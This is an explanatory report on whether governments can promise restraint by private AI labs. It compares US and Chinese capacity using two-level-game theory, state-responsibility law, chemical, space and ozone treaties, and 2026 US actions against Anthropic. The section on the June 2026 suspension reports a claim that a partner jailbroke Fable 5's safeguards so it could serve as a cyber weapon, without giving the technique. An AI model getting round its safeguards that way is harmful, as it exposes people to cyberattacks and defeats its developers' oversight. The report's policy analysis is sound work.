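# Whether governments can commit on behalf of private AI companies: market democracies and China's party-state compared

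## What it means for a government to promise restraint by private companies

Private companies build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI), so a government that wants to limit AI development by agreement with another has to make promises about what those companies will do. Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody in either country will train a model above a certain size. The officials who sign are making a promise about how firms will behave, though they mostly do not own those firms or run their data centres. Some of the firms may think the agreement is a mistake, and any of them might gain by ignoring it.

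A commitment is a promise to another state that the other side can expect the promiser to keep even when breaking it would benefit the promiser. American companies can take their government to court and win. China is a party-state, meaning that the Communist Party directs the government and has its own organisation inside companies and other bodies. Leverage over company managers is only one of several separate abilities that determine whether Beijing can promise more about its firms than Washington can.

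### Who builds the models, and who owns the builders

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are publicly traded. OpenAI and Anthropic grew with money from outside investors, including Microsoft for OpenAI and Amazon and Google for Anthropic. Elon Musk founded xAI and controls it. The federal government does not own a controlling stake in any of them.

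In China the list includes the internet companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, as well as younger firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Most of these companies are also private on paper. Alibaba and Tencent have shareholders around the world, and ByteDance is privately held. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Moonshot and Zhipu raised venture capital, and some of Zhipu's came from state funds.

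*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report for the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that control of the computing power and models on which AI depends is shifting from states to private corporations. It says private companies make the most consequential decisions outside China's "state-directed AI labs", a phrase it uses in passing and does not argue for. State ownership and state direction can each exist without the other, so in either country a list of shareholders shows little about whether the state directs a company.

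### What a state might promise

Industry-wide restraint is a limit that every relevant developer in a country observes. Most proposals for one start with training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023 and gives two reasons for this preference. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and chips are easier to count than ideas or data because they are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain.

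The proposals differ widely on how much training compute should trigger controls. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would start at 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge at 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues at 10²⁴ and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵. For comparison, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Some proposals also set a ceiling: Bilge would forbid any training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, the threshold also has to fall over time, and Scholefield and colleagues cite one suggestion that officials revise it every couple of months. A government that promises a compute cap therefore promises to keep tightening a rule on its own companies for as long as the agreement lasts.

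A state could instead promise that no company will release a model until evaluators have checked it for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Scholefield and colleagues describe the science of such testing as immature, and they quote the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A state can more easily promise that models will be tested than that the models which pass will be harmless.

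Incident reporting is a lighter burden. Companies tell their government about serious accidents or misuse, and the government passes on a warning. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to pass on such warnings. A pause is the heaviest burden, since it stops work that companies have already paid for. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes could halt development when the risk is unacceptable. The institutes would need power over private firms, which only the governments that sign the treaty could give them.

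### The two-level game

A government may break a promise it meant to keep because it cannot win support for it at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, pictured each national leader as playing at two tables at once. A deal holds only if it survives at both. The leader faces foreign counterparts at the international table (Level I) and legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers at the domestic table (Level II).

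Putnam called the domestic stage ratification, by which he meant a US Senate vote or any other process, formal or informal, that an agreement needs before anyone can carry it out. In one of his examples, a debtor government agrees to an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund, but labour unions withhold the cooperation it requires. AI companies could be in the same position as the unions. They have no vote on a treaty, but a cap on training runs takes effect only if they keep to it.

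Putnam distinguished two ways of breaking a promise. In voluntary defection, a government could keep its word but chooses not to because cheating pays. Involuntary defection happens when a government wants to comply but cannot make its own side do so. His examples include Japanese prime minister Eisaku Sato's promise to President Nixon during a dispute over textile exports around 1970, which Sato proved unable to keep.

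Threatening retaliation may discourage a government from cheating. It does much less when the government wants to comply but lacks the means, though it may push the government to look harder for them. An outsider often cannot tell which kind of breach has occurred, and Putnam noted that a calculating negotiator may pass off a voluntary defection as an involuntary one. For example, a government could let a favoured lab exceed a compute cap and then claim that the company had acted alone.

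Weakness at home can also help a government in bargaining. Putnam calls the full range of deals that would win domestic approval the win-set. A leader with a small win-set can credibly refuse concessions, but is also at greater risk of involuntary defection. When a government is known for firm control over its companies, its promises seem more deliverable, but other states can press it for more. If a company then breaks the rules, few people will believe that the government could not prevent it.

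All of this applies outside democracies too. Putnam stressed that ratification need not be democratic, citing the Japanese military's special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. China's government also has to negotiate at home, because ministries, provincial governments, the armed forces and large companies can all hold up a policy as it is carried out, even where none of them can vote it down.

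### From a signature to a restrained company

In the negotiations before the Bonn economic summit of 1978, as Putnam tells it, the American side worked to persuade its partners that President Carter faced severe domestic limits on energy policy, and that within those limits he could deliver. For a promise about AI companies, the ability to deliver and to be believed breaks down into four steps:

1. Authority: the government has the power, in law or in practice, to tell the firms what to do.
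2. Enforcement: it can detect breaches and punish them heavily enough that breaking the rule does not pay.
3. Reach: its authority and enforcement cover every relevant actor, including small developers and companies that train models in foreign data centres.
4. Visibility: the other state can see that authority, enforcement and reach are in place.

A government can manage some of these and fail at the rest. For example, a legislature might pass a strict testing law but not fund anyone to apply it. Chatham House describes regulators that lack the computing resources and technical staff to evaluate frontier models, so they depend on what developers choose to report. The British government committed £100 million over two years when it set up its AI safety institute in 2023. By comparison, industry estimates in the same report put worldwide capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $527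 billion for 2026.

Visibility is the step that depends least on a government's power over companies. A government might hold every lab in the country to a cap and still be unable to prove it, because proof would mean showing foreigners what happens inside the data centres. Wilkinson and colleagues say China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights (a model's trained parameters) and training processes. They also see no incentive for the United States to constrain its industry through international agreements when it can regulate at home if it chooses. This second judgement is about willingness, which can change faster than the ability to inspect.

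### When a company's act counts as the state's

International law has rules on who is responsible for a private company's conduct. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, collected them in a set of articles on state responsibility, which the UN General Assembly took note of in December 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but tribunals have treated several of them as statements of existing law.

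International law does not generally treat the conduct of private persons as the conduct of the state. The International Law Commission explains in its commentary that a state could in theory be held responsible for everyone who has its nationality or registers a company there, but that international law avoids this partly out of respect for the autonomy of people acting on their own account. Private conduct is attributed to the state, meaning it is legally treated as the state's own, only under a short list of exceptions.

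Article 4 covers organs of the state, including legislatures, courts, ministries, and regional and local governments. In a federal democracy such as the United States, if Congress refused to pass a law promised by treaty, or an American state obstructed it, the country as a whole would be in breach. According to the United Nations edition of the articles, a government cannot plead its own law or constitution as an excuse, and where a treaty requires a state to enact a law, failing to enact it is already a breach. Good intentions are no defence unless the obligation itself makes intention relevant, so involuntary defection of this sort is as unlawful as voluntary defection.

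Under article 5, a state is also responsible for the conduct of bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they exercise it. The Commission gives the example of a private security firm that runs a prison. A company that trains a language model for sale would not normally qualify.

Article 8 bears most on AI companies. It attributes private conduct to a state when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and the control must extend to the specific conduct at issue. The International Court of Justice found that heavy American subsidies to the contra rebels in Nicaragua, and the rebels' general dependence on the United States, were not enough. The International Law Commission treats even a state-owned company as separate from the state, unless the company exercises public powers or the state uses its ownership or control specifically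 to bring about a particular result.

So under these rules, if a Chinese lab broke a compute cap on its own initiative, the breach would be about as private as one by an American lab. That would change if a party committee ordered the breach. According to the commentary to article 4, practice as well as formal law can show whether a body is an organ of the state, so one could argue that a Communist Party body is one. Another government would still have to prove that the order existed.

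Article 11 covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own after the fact. Iran became responsible for the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran in this way, after its leaders approved the seizure and decided to prolong it. Approval alone is not enough, so an official who congratulated a lab on a forbidden model would probably not make the training run an act of the state. A government that took over the model and defended the run as national policy might do so.

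Where none of these articles applies, the state still has a weaker duty of due diligence, which requires it to take reasonable measures to prevent the harm. In the embassy case, Iran was responsible for failing to protect the building, though not, as such, for what private militants did on the first day. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), a digest of an advisory opinion by the International Court of Justice, records the same reasoning applied to industry. A state may be responsible if it fails to exercise due diligence by not passing the rules needed to limit emissions by private actors. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends the argument to AI, saying that because states must protect life, they must take precautions against dangerous systems whether public or private enterprises design them. This is a scholarly argument, and applying the reasoning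 about carbon emissions to AI is still an analogy.

Negotiators can write a stronger promise than the general rules require. The International Law Commission notes that a specific undertaking or guarantee displaces those rules, so a state could agree to answer for every developer on its territory. If a state has promised only diligence, a lab could evade a well-run inspection system and train a forbidden model without putting its government in breach. The other state would then face the model with no legal complaint against that government.

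### The arithmetic of the weakest link

Reach is harder when there are more companies to cover. Suppose, as an illustration, that each company has a 98% chance of complying, independently of the others. Multiplying these probabilities gives an 82% chance that all the companies comply if there are 10 of them, and a 36% chance if there are 50. For a 95% chance that all 50 comply, each would need about a 99.9% chance of complying.

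The chance that every firm complies also falls as the promise lasts longer. If each firm has a 0.98 chance of complying in a given year, and the years are independent too, the chance that 10 firms all comply for five years is again 0.36.

The number of developers a government must answer for therefore depends partly on where the compute threshold is set. A threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, far below what GPT-3 needed, would cover many startups and university groups, while one of 10²⁶ would cover only developers with very large budgets. Raising the threshold reduces the number of developers covered but leaves more models unrestricted.

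Real companies do not decide independently whether to comply. Firms in one country share a regulator, a body of law and a political climate. If all 50 comply when enforcement works and all 50 cheat when it collapses, and enforcement works 98% of the time, then the chance of full compliance is 0.98 however many firms there are, and the rest of the time every firm cheats. Competition also links their decisions, because a lab that sees a rival cheating has a reason to follow. This need not make the first breach more likely, but it makes further breaches more likely once one has occurred.

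Companies also differ. If nine companies each comply with probability 0.999 and a tenth complies with probability 0.80, the average is still close to 0.98, but the chance that all ten comply falls to 0.79. Nearly all of the risk comes from the tenth company, so a government would do better to identify it than to inspect the other nine again.

How much a single breach matters depends on what the state has promised. If a pause is meant to keep anyone from building a particular dangerous system, one lab that carries on can defeat it. One lab can also defeat a compute cap with that purpose, but a cap meant to slow AI development in general can survive a modest overshoot by one firm. If the state has promised testing before release, the damage depends on which model went untested and whether the company can still withdraw it. A single breach does the least damage to a promise of incident reporting.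 If one company in 50 conceals its accidents, the other state still receives warnings from the remaining 49, although a concealed accident may be the one it most needed to hear about.

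## How earlier treaties bound private industry

The United States and China have both made promises to other states about how private companies will behave in industries whose products can do harm abroad. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, foreign inspectors visit commercial factories in both countries. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for private rockets and satellites. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required governments to cut and later end their companies' production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In each case, the state then needed domestic law to make its promise binding on firms.

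### Chemical plants under foreign inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients also go into pesticides, ink and medicines, so Article VI covers civilian industry. It applies to three schedules of chemicals, based on toxicity, past use in weapons and commercial value, and to a broad category of other organic chemicals whose producers might be able to make weapons. Under the US Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), a factory must declare itself if it makes more than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals or more than 30 metric tons of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), makes routine visits to many declared sites. A member state can also demand a "challenge" inspection at any site in another member's territory,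 declared or not.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each member to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state to do, and to enforce that ban through criminal law. According to an OPCW checklist for legislators, national law must also make companies report the information their government needs for its declarations to the OPCW in The Hague.

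The US Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997) recorded, and the United States ratified it the next day. The government then had to give the OPCW declarations about private factories, but no law required the factories to supply them. Congress passed one, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, in October 1998. An executive order in June 1999 required agencies to write the detailed rules. The Commerce Department published a draft in July, and the rules took effect on 30 December. Companies had until 30 March 2000 to file. The first inspection of an American commercial plant took place in May 2000, three years after ratification.

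The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* describes years of disputes between US agencies and more than two years of technical non-compliance. The OPCW had to move some of the American inspections it had scheduled for 1999 to other countries, whose governments resented the extra visits. By May 2000, the OPCW had inspected industrial sites abroad more than 300 times, including some owned by foreign subsidiaries of American companies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000). The administration that fell behind had itself pressed the Senate to ratify, so the episode looks more like what Putnam calls involuntary defection than a decision to cheat.

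Opposition to the treaty did not come from the large chemical companies. Nine days before the Senate vote, Fred Webber of the Chemical Manufacturers Association testified at a hearing that his industry had helped write the inspection and record-keeping procedures and had tried them out in its own plants (U.S. Senate, *Chemical Weapons Convention*). The industry also had money at stake, because the treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it. Clinton (1997) warned in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* that American firms could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in sales if the Senate voted no.

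Smaller manufacturers saw less benefit. Kevin Kearns, who spoke for about 1,000 mostly family-owned firms, told the senators that an inspection could cost a company between $10,000 and $500,000 and that only the multinationals could afford that. The Bureau of Industry and Security's five-year review, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), put the average cost at about $24,000, near the bottom of his range and 55% below the government's own forecast. Webber's estimate of the treaty's scope proved too low. He had spoken of some 200 facilities with both reporting and inspection duties, but by 2006 more than 640 American sites had to declare themselves, and 97% of those were open to inspection.

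American officials kept considerable control over the visits. If an owner refuses entry, the government needs a warrant, a safeguard Clinton announced shortly before the Senate voted. The implementing act lets the President refuse an inspection on national-security grounds and bars chemical samples from leaving the country. Government escorts decide which parts of a plant the inspectors may enter. Other members got a real but limited view of American industry through 67 inspections by February 2006. According to the Bureau, all of them demonstrated compliance.

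The Supreme Court set a further limit in a case that did not involve industry. Federal prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond with possessing a chemical weapon after she spread a toxic chemical on the mailbox, car and front door of a woman her husband had made pregnant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014). The Court unanimously reversed her conviction in June 2014. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress had not clearly meant the law to reach "a purely local crime", as quoted in the ABA Journal's *Romantic-rival injury attempt isn't covered by federal chemical-weapons law, SCOTUS says*. The majority left open whether a treaty can give Congress powers it would otherwise lack. Congress can regulate a frontier lab's business without relying on a treaty because the lab sells across state lines. A treaty rule about what individuals may run on their home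 computers would be closer to Bond's case.

When China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, on the same day as the United States, it already had rules for its companies. The State Council, China's cabinet, had issued regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995. Only producers designated by the central authorities may make the most dangerous class, and making most of the others requires a special permit. Provincial offices collect the data for a national office, which deals with the OPCW. China has one of the largest sets of declared chemical sites of any member, and the OPCW inspects them as it does other members' sites. China had rules in place early largely because its cabinet can issue regulations without waiting for a legislature. It did not amend its criminal code to punish the illegal manufacture, trade, transport or storage of poisonous substances until December 2001.

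Both countries were ahead of most member states. By February 2006, only 35% of members had adopted all the laws and administrative measures that Article VII requires, according to OPCW figures cited in the Bureau's review.

### Private rockets as a state responsibility

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union proposed that only states should operate in space. The United States wanted companies to be allowed too, and AT&T already had a communications satellite, Telstar, in orbit. Under the compromise in Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, companies may operate in space, but their state bears international responsibility for what they do and must authorise and continually supervise them.

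On the usual reading, this reverses the general rule that a private company's conduct is not the state's own, so showing due diligence may not be enough for a state to avoid responsibility. The Liability Convention of 1972 adds a financial motive, because a launching state must pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was at fault.

Governments carried out these duties by requiring companies to get licences. When the Texan company Space Services launched a test rocket in 1982, no single American agency was in charge of private launches, so the company needed approvals from several. Congress passed the Commercial Space Launch Act two years later. The Federal Aviation Administration now reviews a proposed launch's safety, payload and effect on foreign policy, and requires the company to buy insurance. American companies need its licence even when they launch from another country. China introduced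 launch permits in 2002, when state enterprises still carried out all its launches. In 2019, iSpace became the first private Chinese company to reach orbit.

Licensing does not stop every breach. In January 2018 the Californian startup Swarm Technologies put four tiny satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket, although the Federal Communications Commission had refused permission because they might be too small to track. The commission fined the company $900,000 that December. An unlicensed AI model would be harder to find than Swarm's satellites, which anyone with the right radar could detect, because a company can keep the model on its own servers.

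### Why DuPont accepted a ban on its own product

The Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Each government agreed to cap national production and consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. The 1987 text required countries to freeze both at 1986 levels and then halve them by the late 1990s. Later amendments required developed countries to stop almost all production by 1996.

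The US Environmental Protection Agency divided the national CFC quota among producers and importers according to their 1986 output and imports. Only five American companies made CFCs, so the agency had few factories to watch. Firms could trade their allowances, and from 1990 a federal tax took some of the profit created by scarcity. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol banned trade in the gases with countries outside the treaty, so that no government could stay out and supply the members. When smuggling grew in the 1990s, members agreed to license all imports and exports of the gases.

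DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and had fought regulation for years, but in 1986 it supported an international limit. Historians disagree about its main motive, but it had several reasons to favour one. American producers expected strict rules at home, and a treaty would impose the same cost on their European competitors. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. It was also developing substitutes that would cost more and would find few buyers while CFCs were still on sale. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel under NASA reported ozone loss over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

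China did not join the Montreal Protocol until 1991, after the members had agreed to create a fund for developing countries' costs. It then received more time to phase out CFCs and money to close plants. It ended almost all CFC production in 2007, ahead of its deadline, though some Chinese factories later made CFC-11 illegally. Beijing had thus made a promise that depended on many scattered producers, and other governments paid part of the cost of keeping it.

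### How far frontier AI resembles these industries

Frontier AI most resembles these industries in how few companies develop it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects international rules to concern only five to ten of the world's biggest companies. He adds that many steps in the AI chip supply chain involve one to three firms, while each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

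Inspection is easier when there are few sites, but the Chemical Weapons Convention has worked with many. In the United States, it has relied on about one inspection for every ten declared sites over nearly six years. Inspections that infrequent can deter a company from keeping false records, but they would be a poor safeguard for an AI pause that a single lab could defeat.

A large data centre is also hard to hide. Belfield projects that by 2030 the largest training runs could draw five gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. The building shows how much computing a company can do but not what it is computing. Chemical plants pose a similar problem because the same equipment can make a pesticide or a weapon ingredient, but chemical inspectors have a list of substances to look for. AI evaluators have nothing as definite. Scholefield and colleagues relay an argument that a model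 that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A compute cap, like the chemical thresholds, at least gives inspectors a quantity to check.

AI has no good counterpart to DuPont's substitutes, which cooled refrigerators without destroying ozone. A lab under a compute cap can make up for lost compute with a better algorithm, but the resulting model carries the same risk the cap was meant to prevent. A pause would also be far more costly for OpenAI and Anthropic than the CFC ban was for DuPont, because advanced models are their main business, while DuPont was giving up about 2% of its revenue. Testing before release, or incident reporting, is closer to the chemical treaty, because the company keeps selling its product and bears the cost of being checked.

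Even that kind of checking requires companies to trust inspectors with their secrets, and that trust depends on the details. The American drug makers' trade association supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. But Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the industry lobbied against an inspection protocol for the treaty on biological weapons because it feared losing trade secrets. AI companies have similar worries about model weights, which a thief could copy in full.

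### Belfield's plan to borrow from the nuclear regime

Belfield takes his model from nuclear energy and treats the chemical inspectorate only as a parallel. His plan starts with national law. Companies would notify their government before a very large training run and might later need its approval, as rocket companies do before a launch. An International AI Agency, based on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would then set common standards and verify that companies and governments follow them. It could begin by comparing what companies publish with what they promised, then monitor chips remotely, and eventually send inspectors to check randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering.

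A Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield models on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would put pressure on countries to join. Members would export large quantities of advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. This resembles the trade bans in the chemical and ozone treaties, except that outsiders would lose an input they need to make the product. Belfield thinks it would work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country could not rely on a stockpile. He also thinks a basic registry of who holds the chips could start with reports from only six companies, including the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC.

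Critics of the nuclear analogy object that governments do not agree on the danger from AI as they did on the danger from nuclear material in 1957. Belfield replies that governments already agree more than critics think and that testing will supply further evidence. Critics also object that software is intangible, and he answers that training it takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. He concedes that chip controls encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries, and that countries without access may resent the arrangement as they resent the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. He also writes that his scenarios would be much less motivating if large data centres became unnecessary because of better algorithms or training spread across many sites.

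The institutions Belfield proposes could also take decades to set up, as he acknowledges. The IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the agency was founded. The national rules he wanted to build on have already proved fragile, since President Trump revoked the American executive order on AI reporting in January 2025.

The plan is weakest on the commitment that matters most, the one between Washington and Beijing. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at the chip export controls and Western fear of espionage. He suggests that the chip agreement could bring China back in, since China could regain access to advanced chips by accepting verification. Beijing would then have to open its data centres in return for a promise that American and allied companies would keep supplying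 it, but a later US president could stop the sales.

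## What the US government can order an AI company to do

Congress has not passed a law requiring a licence to train or release an AI model. A president who promised another state that American companies would hold back would therefore have to rely on statutes written for other purposes. The main ones are the Defense Production Act of 1950, export-control law, emergency economic powers, and the rules that let the government refuse to buy from a supplier. Between February and June 2026, officials used or threatened to use all of these except the emergency powers against one company, Anthropic, so there is now some evidence of how they work.

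### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Its main compulsory provision is 50 U.S.C. § 4511(a), which *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) divides into two parts. Under the priorities power, the president can make a company fill a government order before its other orders, and agencies routinely use this power, even for software. The president can also make a capable company accept a contract, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. A company that refuses risks criminal penalties.

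The government used these broader powers to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but they are otherwise largely untested. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), before using them the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

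The act is designed to get goods made and delivered, so it is poorly suited to ordering a pause. The best argument that it allows a compute cap would probably rest on the word "facilities". A president could declare data-centre capacity scarce, reserve most of it for defence work and leave each lab a fixed amount for training. Such an order could cover the whole industry and take effect within days. But no president has tried it, and a court might well question whether a rule that leaves chips idle counts as allocation. The president also cannot use the act to take over the data centres, because Congress let its requisition power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes.

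The Defense Production Act also lets the government and private companies make voluntary agreements for national defence. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported that the Trump administration invoked this provision in June 2026 to deal with munitions shortages. Such agreements might be useful to AI labs that wanted to slow down together, because the act gives participants a defence against antitrust suits, but no lab would have to join.

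Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in 1990–91 and in October and November 2025, and the next expiry date was 30 September 2026. Trump nevertheless invoked the act's financing powers for oil projects on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the act for five years but allow the compulsory powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.

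### The reporting duty of 2023

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the DPA to require every large AI developer to report to the government on its training activities, its model weights, and the results of tests in which specialists attack a model to find its weaknesses. The requirement, in section 4.2, started at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. It relied on the act's Title VII power to gather information, not its power to compel production.

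The reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI only required companies to provide information, so a company that reported an alarming test result could carry on training. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

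The episode gives a foreign government reasons both to rely on a US commitment and to doubt it. The United States set a compute threshold for a whole industry by presidential order, without waiting for Congress, and a treaty cap would need roughly the same mechanism. But because Congress had never voted for the threshold, Trump could end it on his own. Rozenshtein recalls that Republicans had called even this mild duty overreach. A Republican administration nevertheless later threatened Anthropic with the far stronger powers in Title I.

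### Export-control letters and the June 2026 suspension

Export-control law works faster. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter that immediately imposes a licence requirement on a particular export. The bureau does not have to publish a draft and take comments first, as it normally would for a regulation. It has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

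On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter ordering Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to two new products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times (2026), which cited a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg. Both products run on the same underlying model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 was open to the public with safeguards, while Mythos 5 had some of the safeguards lifted and went to a more limited group.

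The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it had switched off both models for every customer, including Americans.

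Lutnick gave no detailed reasons, and the two sides have given different accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown how to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or bypass its safeguards, and turn it into something like a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had found only minor, already known software vulnerabilities, which rival models could also find. It complied, but objected that the government had not followed a transparent process set by statute.

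The suspension ended after 18 days through negotiation. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. In his letter he wrote, without giving details, that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls completely. The official reason, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, was a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands.

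#### Whether the letter was lawful

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two provisions Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a licence requirement when a product may reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick applied this requirement to foreigners of every nationality, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

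It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user receives only answers and the weights stay on the company's servers. The bureau told industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export unless it transfers the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the law did not already cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, that a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it enormous numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But export rules do not treat finished software as a release of its source code merely because someone could, with great effort, reconstruct the code from the software.

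On 18 June four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for a court to strike down.

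#### Whether such letters could impose a pause

Export controls govern who receives a technology, and the June letter covered two finished models. Anthropic could still train a larger one with American staff. It shut the two models down for everyone only because it could not tell foreigners from Americans. Greenberg Traurig now advises AI developers and their customers to consider checking users' nationality. A lab with such checks could obey a similar letter while still serving Americans.

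The government could still do a lot of damage to a lab this way. Frontier labs employ many foreign researchers and sell worldwide, so a licence requirement on every new model would give Commerce leverage over each release. Officials could impose the requirement by writing to each lab, since there are so few, or by publishing a regulation that covers all models above some technical threshold. A January 2025 rule put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May, before anyone had tested it.

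### Emergency economic powers

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat can block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. Sanctions under the act can take effect the day they are announced and can apply to everyone under American jurisdiction. The Treasury already uses the act to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia.

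According to the Harvard Law Review, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act is an even weaker legal basis for the June order than export law. Congress has barred the president from using the act to control "informational materials", which could include what a language model writes. An earlier emergency order on information technology adds little support, because its purpose is to keep dangerous foreign products out of the United States. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

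A domestic pause would be even harder to justify, because an American company training a model in an American data centre involves no obvious foreign interest. Government lawyers might point to foreign shareholders or argue that foreign spies will steal the model, but either argument would stretch a sanctions law into a general power over industry.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government can also stop buying from a company and bar its contractors from using the company's products in government work. The Pentagon did this to Anthropic in 2026, though its complaint was that the company's restrictions were too strict.

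Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified networks. The contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to agree. Officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act and to declare the company a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

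Amodei refused, and on 27 February Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. The administration apparently dropped the DPA threat. Hegseth issued a formal determination on 3 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

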